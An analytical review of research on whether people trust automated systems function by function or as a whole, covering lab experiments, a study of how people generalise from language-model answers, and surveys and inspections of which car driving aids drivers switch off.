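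They also mention that students with one voice may simply have been calibrating better, and the figures offer considerable support for this. Students delegated each room about a third of the time in the first block, so they had seen only about four successes per room when they first rated their trust. By the end of the second block, those with one voice had seen roughly 24 more successes in each reliable room, which should have raised their trust in those rooms. By then they rated the reliable rooms about 44 points above the living room, close to the real 40-point difference in reliability, while students with four voices rated them only 18 points higher. Trust ratings and reliability are different scales, so the close match may be luck, but the students with one voice clearly distinguished more between good and bad functions.

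The four-voice result may be the one that needs explaining. Students in that group saw about 17 more successes in each reliable room, yet their trust in these rooms stayed just above 40. Perhaps good experience raised their trust while the living room's failures lowered it by a similar amount. A third group that completed all 60 trials without any failures would have shown how much trust normally grows with experience. Without that group, the experiment can't distinguish between contrast, calibration and this offsetting effect.

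The number of voices had no significant effect on the pattern of use across rooms. Lopez and colleagues conclude from this that the two groups had similar exposure to the system, so exposure can't explain the difference in trust. But they tested whether the number of voices affected how use of the living room changed relative to the other rooms. That test could miss a general rise in delegation, and by the second block students with one voice were delegating the reliable rooms about half the time, compared with about a third for students with four. The students with one voice may have trusted these rooms more because they had heard more reports of success.

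Use of the living room also fell much less than trust in it. In the one-voice condition, trust fell from 47 to 21, while use fell by only seven percentage points. Students rated their confidence in doing the task unaided above 90 out of 100, and the experiment did not penalise mistakes, so they risked little by continuing to use a function they distrusted. They also left functions they trusted unused about half the time.

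### Fighter pilots and individual differences

Most of this research uses students who have never seen the system before. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment in which Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force and two contractors tested 13 experienced fighter pilots. In a realistic cockpit simulator, each pilot flew six scenarios while monitoring four drones. One drone behaved unreliably in four scenarios, and all the drones worked in the other two. Pilots had to report unusual behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target.

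The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no detectable difference, which fits Kluck's result with appearance. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest drop in trust, and Lyons told Dolan that the finding needs replication. The task may also have encouraged pilots to trust each drone separately, because they had to report which one was misbehaving and then pick the best one. Researchers would need to put novices through the same scenarios to find out whether the pilots' expertise made the difference.

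Averages may also hide differences between people. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes a study by Chung and Yang of how people judge one automated agent in the presence of another. More participants showed assimilation, in which trust in one agent moves towards trust in the other, than contrast, in which it moves away. Others showed no bias.

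Trust can therefore drop slightly on average even when hardly anyone's trust changes by that amount. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 lower their trust in a reliable function by 15 points, 20 raise it by 15 and 40 don't change. The average falls by only three points. An experiment with 13 people could easily miss a drop that small, even though 60 of the 100 changed how much they trusted a function that never failed.

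### Why the results differ

Heavy workload doesn't explain system-wide trust. Rice and Geels found it when participants had nothing else to do, and the pilots didn't show it while flying a simulated jet. Workload may still increase how much one unreliable function lowers trust in the others, since tracking the reliability of four functions separately takes more effort than tracking that of the whole system.

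Lopez and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because some participants had more freedom to choose whether to use the automation. Many of the studies that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure or gave them a difficult main task, which can leave them no practical option but to rely on the automation. The plant operators and the students with the smart home could take over manually whenever they liked. This explanation fits many of the results, but Shaw's students could also choose whether to check a photograph, and they still showed a pull-down.

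Expertise could explain the pilots' results, but not those of the plant experiments, where people learned the job in the laboratory. Military cadets may also have known similar systems, yet Lopez and colleagues list a study that recruited them among those that found a pull-down effect.

There is better evidence that exposure to the particular system matters. Lopez and colleagues found only three studies that ran over several days, two of them by Lee and Moray, and these are among the few that found component-specific trust. In most of the others, participants used the system for about an hour or less. Exposure should also matter because it takes repeated use to tell a reliable function from a faulty one. A function that fails 40% of the time will still work four times in a row about 13% of the time, so four successes aren't enough for a person to be sure that a function is better than the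 faulty one beside it. The chance of the faulty function working 20 times in a row is less than 1 in 20,000. A novice can therefore reasonably let one function's failures affect their view of another, while an experienced user has much less reason to.

The plant's controllers also had different jobs, while the gauges had nearly identical aids. People may reasonably assume that identical aids share the same weaknesses, as Muir and Moray's operators did with two functions of one pump. Shaw similarly notes that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only when the functions really differ. The pilots were an exception because they judged drones separately even though the drones did much the same work.

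Exposure and differences between functions seem the most promising explanations, but the plant experiments had both, so they can't show which matters more. Lopez and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had tested the effect of exposure directly. If exposure matters, car owners should come to judge the functions they use every day separately. After months of driving with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assist, they might well trust one more than the other. Emergency braking may not intervene for years, so a driver's opinion of it could depend much more on how the rest of the car behaves.

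### Judging a language model's abilities

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no fixed list of functions for users to judge. They have to decide whether a good answer about physics is evidence that it can do arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to decide this the human generalization function. It takes a question and the model's answer, and returns a person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly.

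Researchers asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a particular question correctly. Respondents then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most answers to one question didn't change people's beliefs about the other. This is hard to reconcile with fully system-wide trust, under which any mistake should lower people's trust in the model's other abilities. The researchers then focused on pairs that were more likely to change beliefs, and trained programs to predict when beliefs would change.

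The best program could tell a pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs from a pair that hadn't about 81% of the time. The figure was 60% for a program given only whether the model's answer was right, and 69% for one also given whether the two questions came from the same task. People therefore follow predictable rules when they extend a judgement from one question to another, but they don't simply sort a model's abilities by subject.

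A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change what people expected on other questions. For random pairs of questions, the best program estimated the average chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colour was unlikely to affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. This is reasonable with humans, since someone who fails at easy tasks usually fails at hard ones, but language models can be different. One model in the study calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

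Such surprises can make a more capable model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user sees that the first is limited and gives it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. The same user is impressed by the second and gives it all three kinds of problem. If each kind is equally common, the second model gets a third of the problems wrong.

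The researchers looked for this problem in eight real models. They used the same threshold rule for using a model's answer as for heeding an alert, with B as the benefit of a correct answer and C as the harm from a wrong one. They scored how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's actual answers, giving wrong answers more weight as C rose. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) when B and C were equal, which put the threshold at 50%. At a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best (0.392).

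The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and both figures rely on a program's estimates of what people would believe. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about how people generalise may hold for longer, but they cover only beliefs formed after seeing a single answer. People who use a chatbot every day see thousands of answers, and they may learn where it fails, as Lee and Moray's operators learned which controller to trust.

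## Which driving aids do drivers say they switch off, and do they distrust them?

Drivers who use the same aids every day can learn which ones work, and surveys suggest that they come to trust some more than others. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) reports the results of a European survey. The German engineering firm ran it with Kempten University of Applied Sciences for FIA Region I, a federation of motoring clubs. The clubs distributed an online questionnaire, mainly in Germany, Austria and Denmark, and 13,374 people answered questions about adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assist.

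| | Adaptive cruise control | Lane keeping assist |
|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.04 | 3.23 |
| Mean trust, out of 5 | 3.76 | 2.80 |
| Drivers who actively switch it off | 12.8% | 30.7% |
| Main reason for switching it off | Unpleasant interventions (41.3%) | Unpleasant interventions (54.4%) |
| Second reason | Loss of control (22.5%) | Lack of reliability (32.8%) |
| Third reason | Lack of reliability (18.4%) | Unpleasant warnings (27.9%) |

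Of the two functions, drivers trusted lane keeping much less and switched it off more than twice as often. MdynamiX concludes that satisfaction, trust and use are closely related. They may well be, but even if they were unrelated, there would be about a 50% chance that the less trusted of two functions was also the one switched off more often.

The detailed ratings are better evidence that drivers judge the two functions separately. German drivers gave adaptive cruise control 3.90 for reliability and lane keeping 3.13, a gap of 0.77 points, but the gap for ease of use was only 0.36. Among Danish drivers the gaps were similar, at 0.73 and 0.42. If drivers marked lane keeping down on everything because they disliked it, the gaps should be about equal. These reliability ratings are opinions, though, and nobody measured how well the functions worked in the respondents' own cars.

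### What drivers give as their reasons

Respondents could evidently choose several reasons for switching a function off, since the top three for lane keeping add up to 115%. If the percentages are shares of the people who switch each function off, only about a third of those who switch off lane keeping directly cite poor reliability. They make up about 10% of all respondents, compared with 2.4% for adaptive cruise control. This difference of nearly 8 points is less than half of the 18-point gap in switch-off rates. The difference for unpleasant interventions is larger, at about 11 points, and some drivers gave both reasons.

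"Unpleasant intervention" could mean an error, such as a tug at the wheel when the car was nowhere near the line, or a correct but jerky tug. The improvements drivers want suggest that errors are a large part of the problem. For lane keeping, 45.2% asked for more precision, 35.3% for more reliability and 34.3% for better performance in different road situations, while only 14.4% wanted it to be easier to operate.

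"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. A driver might choose it because they want to do the driving themselves or because the car has braked for no reason. Drivers gave it more often than poor reliability as a reason for switching off adaptive cruise control, and among Danish drivers it was the most common reason, at 29.4%. So some drivers probably switch off even a highly rated function because they want to keep control.

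### Country roads and the Danish exception

Drivers' opinions of lane keeping also varied with the roads they used. MdynamiX computed a net satisfaction score by subtracting the percentage of drivers who gave a mark of 1 or 2 from the percentage who gave the top mark of 5. For lane keeping, the score was −7.5 among drivers who mostly used motorways and −24 among those who mostly used country roads.

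We would expect this if drivers judge the function by how well it works for them. DVR (2026), the German Road Safety Council, explains that driving aids reach their limits sooner on country roads, where lane markings may be missing or hard to see and bends are tighter. But the comparison is between different groups of drivers, leaves out Denmark and Luxembourg, and measures satisfaction instead of trust. Drivers also have more reasons to cross a line deliberately on country roads, for example to pass a cyclist, so the function may annoy them more there even when it detects every line correctly.

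About 60% of road deaths in Germany happen on country roads, according to DVR. In the decision model, country roads are probably where a correct intervention has the greatest benefit (B) and where an intervention is least likely to be correct (p). A driver who switches lane keeping off there may be right about its error rate and still give up a worthwhile function.

Denmark was the only country where lane keeping had a positive net satisfaction score and a mean trust score above 3. Danish drivers also switched it off less. MdynamiX offers several explanations, including better roads, newer and better-equipped cars, a motoring club that promotes driving aids, and drivers who make more effort to learn about them. Only 7.5% of Danish respondents had made no conscious effort to get to know their car's aids, compared with 30.6% in Austria.

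MdynamiX also mentions that almost 95% of the Danish respondents were men, who gave slightly higher ratings than women in every country, but this can explain very little of the Danish result. Men rated their satisfaction with lane keeping at 3.26 and women at 3.08. The overall average of 3.23 implies that more than four in five of all respondents were men, so raising the share to 95% would add less than 0.03 points.

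General enthusiasm for automation does not seem to explain this either. Only 33.9% of Danish respondents said they believed in autonomous driving, compared with 41.9% overall and 50.8% in Germany, where drivers trusted lane keeping less. Danish drivers seem to think well of these particular functions.

Danish drivers are right to trust lane keeping more if Danish cars and road markings make it work better, which is one of MdynamiX's explanations. Another is that the motoring club's publicity persuaded them, in which case they may be trusting a function that works no better than it does in Austria. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to drive the same cars in both countries and count the errors.

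### Problems with inferring distrust

The respondents are not typical drivers. They chose to answer a questionnaire from a motoring club, and MdynamiX describes them as frequent drivers with a strong affinity for technology. Half of their cars dated from 2021 or later. Such drivers may tolerate driving aids better than most, or they may be more willing to search the menus for the off switch, so it is hard to say whether the sample makes the rates too high or too low.

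It is also unclear how many drivers go without lane keeping. MdynamiX gives the share who don't use it as 29.7% in some places and 30.8% in another, and one sentence lists 30.8% who don't use it, 30.7% who switch it off and 29.7% who ignore it. The total is about 30% if the non-users and those who switch it off are mostly the same people, and about 60% if they are different people. A later chapter puts the switch-off rates at 31.7% and 13.5% instead of 30.7% and 12.8%, but these small differences don't affect the comparison between the functions.

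A more serious weakness of that comparison is that drivers have to engage adaptive cruise control themselves, whereas lane keeping is usually on from the start. Passingham, in *Is technology ruining new cars?*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, explains that cars lose points in safety ratings if lane keeping is not active by default. Drivers who dislike adaptive cruise control can avoid ever engaging it, and may not think of that as switching it off. In the MdynamiX survey, only 12.8% said they switched it off, but 31% used it less than frequently or not at all.

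The survey also cannot show whether familiarity makes drivers more satisfied or satisfaction makes them more familiar. Drivers who felt very familiar with lane keeping gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.49, and those who felt unfamiliar gave it 1.80. MdynamiX takes this as a reason to inform and train drivers. But the same difference would appear if people who found lane keeping unbearable in the first week switched it off and never became familiar with it.

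A more trusted function can get more use than a less trusted one, but the link between trust and use may reverse among owners of the same function. In its literature review, MdynamiX describes a 2021 survey by DeGuzman and Donmez in which trust in adaptive cruise control was lower among owners who used it more often. These owners had presumably seen more of its failures. DeGuzman and Donmez found no such decline for lane keeping, possibly because drivers already knew its common limitations.

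Some drivers also can't say accurately which functions they have. MdynamiX cites a 2019 study by Le Page and colleagues in which 89% of participants knew they had cruise control, but awareness was only 28.5% for the adaptive version and 25% for lane keeping. Inspections of parked cars avoid this problem because they record the setting itself.

### Truck drivers in Germany

The DVR commissioned a survey of 507 truck drivers that covered more functions. Drivers most often said they switched off lane keeping (56%), followed by intelligent speed assist (16%), which warns drivers who exceed the limit or slows the vehicle, and adaptive cruise control (15%). Fewer said they switched off turning assistants (8%) or emergency braking (5%).

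Published accounts differ on what the 56% measures. The European Transport Safety Council's (ETSC) *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes these drivers as turning lane keeping off. trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems*, a machine-translated trade report, describes them as not using it regularly, which would include occasional users. DVR's own German-language article is closer to ETSC's version, since it describes lane keeping as "regularly" deactivated.

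Even this wording is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. According to trans.info, 19% of the drivers said they frequently switched assistance systems off and another 40% said they did so occasionally, for a total of 59%. If 56% of all drivers regularly switched off lane keeping, then almost all of that 59% must do so regularly, although most of them described it as occasional.

One possible explanation is that each driver who switches systems off named only one. The five percentages would then add up to 100, which they do, though this could be a coincidence. Lane keeping would be the main target for 56% of the 59% who switch something off, or about a third of all drivers, which is close to MdynamiX's 30.7%. The 5% for emergency braking would include only the drivers who object to it most, not everyone who ever switches it off.

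Just under 37% of the drivers surveyed tended to distrust the systems or did not trust them at all. Since 59% switched something off at least occasionally, at least 22% of all the drivers did so without expressing general distrust. Almost 80% considered the systems useful, so at least 39% switched something off even though they found the systems useful overall. The trust question covered assistance systems in general, so these drivers may still have distrusted the particular function they switched off.

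Some of the drivers' reasons had little to do with accuracy. DVR reports that drivers don't use lane keeping when they see no benefit in it, can't understand its interventions or feel patronised by it. Around 53% of the drivers found warnings, interventions or false alarms distracting or annoying.

ETSC attributes the switching off largely to poor training, since about 32% of the drivers had received no instruction and 45% had learned informally from colleagues. Poor training may well raise the overall rate of switching off. But the same drivers were equally untrained in emergency braking, which they seldom named as a feature they switched off. Poor training could therefore explain why they named lane keeping so much more often only if it mattered more for that feature, perhaps because lane keeping intervenes more often and so gives drivers more behaviour to misunderstand.

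### Car owners in Britain

Which? surveyed about 1,560 British car owners in January 2025 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. It asked about five functions, and 54% of the owners had switched off at least one of them at least some of the time.

Speed assist was the aid drivers most often said they switched off (46%), followed by lane keeping (42%), emergency braking (34%), drowsiness monitoring (32%) and blind-spot monitoring (30%). Adaptive cruise control was not one of the five. Most people who switched off speed assist said they didn't need it, which is a judgement about its usefulness more than its accuracy. Half of those who switched off lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Only finding it dangerous clearly implies distrust, but Which? combined all three complaints in one figure.

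Lane keeping is among the systems drivers most often say they switch off in both the British and German surveys, but the rates for other systems differ widely. The difference is most striking for emergency braking, at 34% in Britain and 5% among German truck drivers. The British figure includes anyone who had switched the function off at least some of the time, even just once in a car wash. If the German drivers each named only one system, that would also have lowered the rates for all but the most unpopular systems.

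The British figures suggest that many of these drivers were not very selective. The five rates add up to 184%, so if every car had all five functions, the 54% who switched anything off would have switched off an average of 3.4 each. Many cars lack some of the functions, so the true average is lower. Still, the rates for lane keeping (42%) and emergency braking (34%) are close enough that many drivers may be objecting to driving aids in general. Passingham also points out that many cars don't let drivers switch off ordinary lane keeping without losing the emergency version, so some drivers who switched off the emergency version may have only wanted to switch off the ordinary one.

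### Why headline rates range from about 20% to 60%

| Reported by | People asked | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trans.info | German truck drivers | Switching off any aid frequently | 19% |
| MdynamiX | Car drivers, mostly in three countries | Actively switching off lane keeping | 30.7% |
| Which? | British car owners | Switching off lane keeping at least some of the time | 42% |
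| Which? | British car owners | Switching off any of five aids at least some of the time | 54% |
| trans.info | German truck drivers | Switching off any aid at least occasionally | 59% |

The lowest and highest rates in this table come from the same 507 truck drivers. They differ only because the higher rate includes drivers who switch aids off occasionally.

Surveys also find a higher switch-off rate when they ask about any function instead of a particular one. Suppose a car has five functions, 15% of drivers switch off each one, and these choices are independent. About 44% of drivers (0.85⁵) would leave all five on, and the other 56% would switch off at least one. In practice, the same people tend to switch off several functions, so the real increase is smaller.

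The type of driver may matter less than the wording of the survey question. CV Show News' *Drivers are switching off useful safety systems* (2024) describes research by the insurer Allianz in which the share of truck and van drivers switching systems off ranged from 47% in Italy to 54% in Britain and France. The British rate matches the one Which? found among car owners. The commercial drivers also gave familiar reasons, calling the systems impractical, annoying or unnecessary, or saying that they sometimes didn't work properly.

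### Do drivers switch off the least accurate functions?

Engineers who test cars agree with drivers that speed assist and lane keeping make many mistakes. According to Passingham, speed assist may read a sign on a parallel road, mistake an unofficial 5 mph sign for 50, or read a weight limit of "3 t" as a speed limit of 30. Lane keeping works poorly on narrow roads and often fails to respond to parked cars and cyclists. Richard Schram of Euro NCAP, which gives European cars their safety ratings, told Passingham that some lane-keeping and speed-assist systems were too aggressive or intervened against the driver's will, which created more risks.

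Some of these errors result from a deliberate choice, which again follows the fail-safe approach to alarm thresholds. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, explained that his organisation looks for the safest car rather than the one with the fewest false interventions, and that the two goals often conflict.

But these are expert opinions about individual functions, and a proper ranking would need error rates for all of them on the same roads. Euro NCAP's tests of assisted driving, as MdynamiX summarises them, mainly show how designs of the same function differ. For example, speed assist is more accurate with a camera and map data than with a camera alone, and lane keeping scores best when it steers early and smoothly. Distrust of lane keeping could therefore be justified in some cars but not others, which an average trust score of 2.80 doesn't show.

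Crash statistics can be used to compare the functions' safety benefits, but not their accuracy. MdynamiX cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, who estimated that emergency braking could prevent about 19% of all crashes, lane keeping 1.8% and adaptive cruise control 1.5%. These figures fit German truck drivers' apparent reluctance to switch off emergency braking, but they don't explain the preference for cruise control over lane keeping, since lane keeping prevents at least as many crashes. MdynamiX also mentions a Dutch insurance study in which adaptive cruise control was associated with more crashes, though this is a single result.

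Respondents to the MdynamiX survey said they expected safety above all from both cruise control and lane keeping. Crashes are too rare for most drivers to judge from experience how well either function delivers it. But they can observe every minute whether cruise control keeps a sensible distance, and they can feel lane keeping pull at the wheel when it shouldn't. Their trust may fairly reflect how the functions behave on ordinary days without being a good guide to how much each one protects them.

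If trust follows accuracy, it should also rise as the functions improve. Al-Ani considers lane keeping in forthcoming models "massively improved", but MdynamiX found no correlation between the age of a respondent's car and satisfaction with either function. MdynamiX suggests that buyers of new cars expect more. Newer cars also have more compulsory warnings, including the speed-assist beeps that Schram blames on the European Commission, and drivers tired of the noise may not much appreciate improvements in the steering.

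## How much of the switching off comes from the alert and the off switch?

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, have inspected cars instead of relying on drivers' reports. They looked at three sets of cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. All the lane systems they counted kept their last setting when the driver restarted the car.

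In 2015 the researchers inspected 265 Hondas. Only a third had lane departure warning on, but all except one had forward collision warning on. In 2016 they inspected 983 cars from nine makers, and IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that lane systems were on in 51%. Drivers usually left other features on. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) reports that front crash prevention (collision warnings, automatic braking or both) was on in 93% of the cars that had it, blind-spot monitoring in 99% and driver-monitoring alerts in 90%.

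By 2023, drivers left lane systems on almost as often as front crash prevention. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, found lane systems on in 87% of 2,384 cars from six makers. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) gives 96% for front crash prevention, but that figure covers only 293 cars. Most of the others either didn't let drivers switch it off or turned it back on at restart. The only vehicles with it completely off were Ford F-150 pickups, which have an off setting because owners may fit a snowplough to the front bumper.

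A car's setting at a dealership might differ from the one its driver uses on the road. Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt avoided this problem in *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles* by reading the crash recorders of 150 Hondas that had been in accidents. Front crash prevention was on in 149 of them and the lane system in 73, or 49%. But the 149 may be weak evidence of what drivers wanted, because front crash prevention, once switched off, would stay off on the next trip in only nine of the 374 Hondas in the 2023 inspections.

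Reagan and colleagues also surveyed some owners from the 2016 inspections. Those whose lane systems were switched off were more likely to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary. Even a correct warning can be distracting and unnecessary, for example when a driver changes lanes on an empty road without signaling.

### Vibrations and beeps

In the 2016 inspections, lane warnings that vibrated the seat or steering wheel were on in 54% of the cars that had them, compared with 46% for warnings that beeped. Any of several other differences between the two groups could explain the eight-point gap. The carmaker usually decides which kind of alert a car has, so the groups also differed in make and price, and probably in how well their cameras detected lane markings.

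*Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016) offers better evidence, collected remotely over about a year from 1,958 owners of 2013-model General Motors cars. Cadillac drivers could choose between beeps and a vibrating seat, and chose the seat for 90% of their driving. With the vibrating seat, they had lane warnings off 38% of the time, compared with 71% for drivers of the Chevrolet Equinox, which could only beep.

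Changes over time weaken the explanation that Cadillac and Chevrolet buyers are different kinds of people. All the cars left the factory with lane warnings on. Over roughly the first 10,850 miles, the share of trips with the warnings off rose from 38% to 78% in the Chevrolet Equinox, but only from 32% to 40% in the XTS, one of the two Cadillac models. The gap between these models grew from 6 points to 38. If Chevrolet buyers simply disliked driving aids more, the gap should have been wide from the start. They more likely disliked something they experienced in the car. The beeping is an obvious candidate, although nobody asked the drivers for their reasons.

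The type of alert doesn't explain why drivers treat lane warnings and collision warnings so differently. The Equinox beeped for both, yet its drivers had collision warnings off only 17% of the time. Drivers of Cadillacs with the vibrating seat had them off 6% of the time.

The frequency of the warnings is a more promising explanation. With warnings on, a typical car gave about 37 lane warnings per 100 miles. At the default setting, it also gave about one warning of an imminent collision and eight for following too closely over that distance. If every warning is equally annoying, lane warnings bother the driver about four times as much as the other two kinds combined. In the decision model, that much annoyance can make a function not worth keeping on, even if drivers trust it as much as the others.

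### Buttons and menus

Most lane systems in the 2016 inspections had an off button. In the Volvo XC90, drivers had to go through several menu steps to turn the system off, and it was on in 86% of cars, compared with 51% overall. But this was a single model, and its lane system could steer. Drivers were already more likely to leave on systems that steer or brake than systems that only warn, so the menu can't explain the whole 35-point difference.

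By 2023 about half the cars had menus, which allowed a broader comparison. Cox and colleagues found lane systems on in 93% of cars with a menu and 81% of cars with a button. Systems with a menu were still 15% more likely to be on after they adjusted for maker, vehicle age, mileage, type of lane system and the insured driver's age and sex. However, only Volvo, Honda and Mazda offered menus, in some cases only on newer models, which may also have had better software.

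Mazda used a button in some cars and a menu in others, which allows a comparison within one maker. The lane system was on in 99% of the 452 Mazdas with a button and in all 254 with a menu. The cars with a menu also had a button that switched off several aids until the next start, so some of their drivers may have pressed it on every trip without affecting the recorded setting.

An easy off switch evidently doesn't make people switch off a function they are happy with. The Honda inspections were weak evidence of this too. According to ITS International, the Honda CR-V had a button for switching off collision braking, but the system was on in all six CR-Vs the researchers saw.

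Putting the off switch in a menu probably most affects drivers who want the function off but not enough to search for the setting. Their cars count as "on", which makes the function look more popular than it is. A button can make it look less popular than it is, because a driver might press it to get through some roadworks and forget to press it again, and the car will keep the function off for months.

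### Speed warnings on the screen and out loud

Speed warnings come close to the ideal comparison, which would vary the alert but not its accuracy. The same camera or map data can trigger both a flashing speed-limit sign and a sound. IIHS reports that visual warnings were on in 71% of cars (70% in the full paper) and audible warnings in only 14%.

Only 2% of the Mazdas had the warning sound on, but most drivers may never have turned it on in the first place. The owner's manual for the 2017 Mazda CX-5 describes a factory setting that displays the speed limit but gives no warning. If the other Mazdas had the same factory setting, most drivers left it unchanged, because 77% of the Mazdas were set that way.

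Volvos made up 580 of the 763 cars that could give an audible warning, and 15% of the Volvos had it on. Cox and colleagues did not know Volvo's factory setting. If Volvo delivered these cars with the sound off, the drivers of that 15% turned it on, and the other drivers may never have touched the setting. Of the 19 Hyundais and Kias that could give an audible warning, 16 had it on. In the Kias, the sound was a standard part of the system. Nineteen cars are too few to say much about drivers' preferences, but they show that the 14% depends heavily on which makers were in the sample.

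In 2016, Reagan and colleagues had already found most optional settings at their factory defaults. Cox and colleagues also found that cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have speed warnings on, after adjusting for maker. Some owners may like driving aids in general and others may never open the menu, and neither group would be judging each function separately.

Even so, drivers probably object to some accurate warnings. Cox and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of drivers said they would accept a warning sound at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. The system could be equally accurate in both cases, but drivers see less need for a warning when they are barely over the limit.

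### Why lane systems went from 51% to 87%

IIHS attributes the increase to better designs and growing acceptance of crash avoidance systems. The researchers also inspected a different mix of cars. Mazdas and Volvos had the highest rates, at 99% and 93%, and made up 60% of the 2023 sample, partly because the researchers spent twice as long at those dealerships. The other four makers ranged from 56% for Kia to 78% for Ford. If each of the six makers counted equally, the overall rate would be 77%.

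The published figures allow rough estimates of how much several changes could have contributed to the 36-point rise.

| Change | Possible contribution | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More Mazdas and Volvos in the sample | About 10 points | The rate falls from 87% to 77% if all six makers count equally |
| Systems that steer or brake, not just warn | About 9 points | Their share rose from 44% to 99%, and in 2016 they were 35% more likely to be on |
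| Vibrations instead of beeps | At most 8 points | The 2016 difference, if every car had changed from beeps to vibrations |
| Menus instead of buttons | About 6 points | The rate falls from 87% to 81% if every car matches those with buttons |

These estimates add up to 33 points, almost the whole rise, but they overlap. A Volvo with active steering, a vibrating wheel and a menu would count towards all four rows. The true combined effect is probably smaller, and working out how much smaller would require data on individual cars from both years. Even so, the estimates show that the rate could have risen a long way without any driver coming to trust lane systems more.

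The mix of makers can't be the whole explanation, because Cox and colleagues found that rates also rose within Ford, Honda and Volvo when they compared only systems that could steer or brake. Honda's overall rate rose from 33% in the 2015 inspections to 75% in 2023, with the crash recorders' 49% in between. But Honda changed several things at once. By 2023, nearly all the cars in the sample could correct the driver's course, Honda's main lane alert was a vibrating steering wheel, and some Hondas had menus.

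Drivers probably also responded to how well the systems worked. Cox and colleagues describe a 2019 study that compared lane systems from the 2016 inspections. The systems that drivers kept on more often also intervened earlier and prevented more drifts out of the lane. In another 2019 study, drivers who agreed that a system detected lane lines consistently were more likely to say they would leave it on. This is the closest that the inspections and related studies come to showing that drivers' choices follow a function's performance. But a system that steers early may also feel smoother, so comfort could explain part of the result.

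The 87% includes cars in which the lane system only warned the driver. The function that corrects the car's course was on in 75% of all the cars. Among Fords, 42% had only the warning on and 35% had the correction on. Many Ford drivers may have accepted a warning about a drift but not wanted the car to correct it, although the factory setting could again be responsible.

### Owners who don't know what their car can do

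For *Do I have it?* (2026), Mohammad, Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from the 2021 model year or later. A Consumer Reports catalogue listed both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assist as standard on all of these cars, but 17.1% of owners said their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it lacked lane keeping.

About 73% of owners were very or fully confident in their answers about adaptive cruise control, and 78% were that confident about lane keeping, which they more often got wrong. Owners who were wrong and unsure were especially likely to say they had never tried the function or had no information about it. Those who were right and confident more often said they had used it or that a dealer had explained it.

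The catalogue describes models and trims, not each respondent's own car, so a few owners may have been right to disagree with it. Because every car supposedly had both functions, the survey also couldn't detect owners who believed their car had a function it lacked. The respondents came from an online panel and were younger than typical owners of new cars, but their age made no clear difference to accuracy. Accuracy did vary with the age of the car. About 61% of owners of 2021 models were right about lane keeping, compared with more than 90% of owners of 2025 models.

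Drivers who don't know about adaptive cruise control never engage it, which a researcher could mistake for distrust. But drivers who don't know about lane keeping will probably leave it on, and so could appear to approve of it. They may account for some of the 87% of cars that had it on in the IIHS inspections. Ignorance therefore can't easily explain why drivers switch off lane keeping more than other aids, and more might switch it off if they knew they could.

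There is similar evidence from used cars. Cox and colleagues expected used-car buyers to have fewer aids on, because earlier research had found that they trusted and understood the technology less than new-car buyers did. Instead, lane systems were on in 89% of used cars and 86.5% of cars with their first owner, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjustment. The researchers suggest that sellers explain how to switch the systems off less often when the car is used.

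### Euro NCAP's tests on public roads

European carmakers now have more reason to fix the errors that drivers complain about. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that its 2026 safety ratings would take account of criticism that driving aids give annoying warnings and intervene too much. It now checks on public roads whether cars show the correct speed limit. Adriano Palao, who manages its work on driving aids, told What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* that Euro NCAP used to rely on manufacturers' own claims about how accurate their systems were.

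Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires testers to drive each car at least 2,000 km through three to five countries, with at least a tenth of the distance at night. They measure the share of the distance over which the car shows the correct speed limit and the share of limit changes it handles correctly. A car earns two points for exceeding 80% on distance and two for exceeding 70% on changes, out of 40 points for vehicle assistance.

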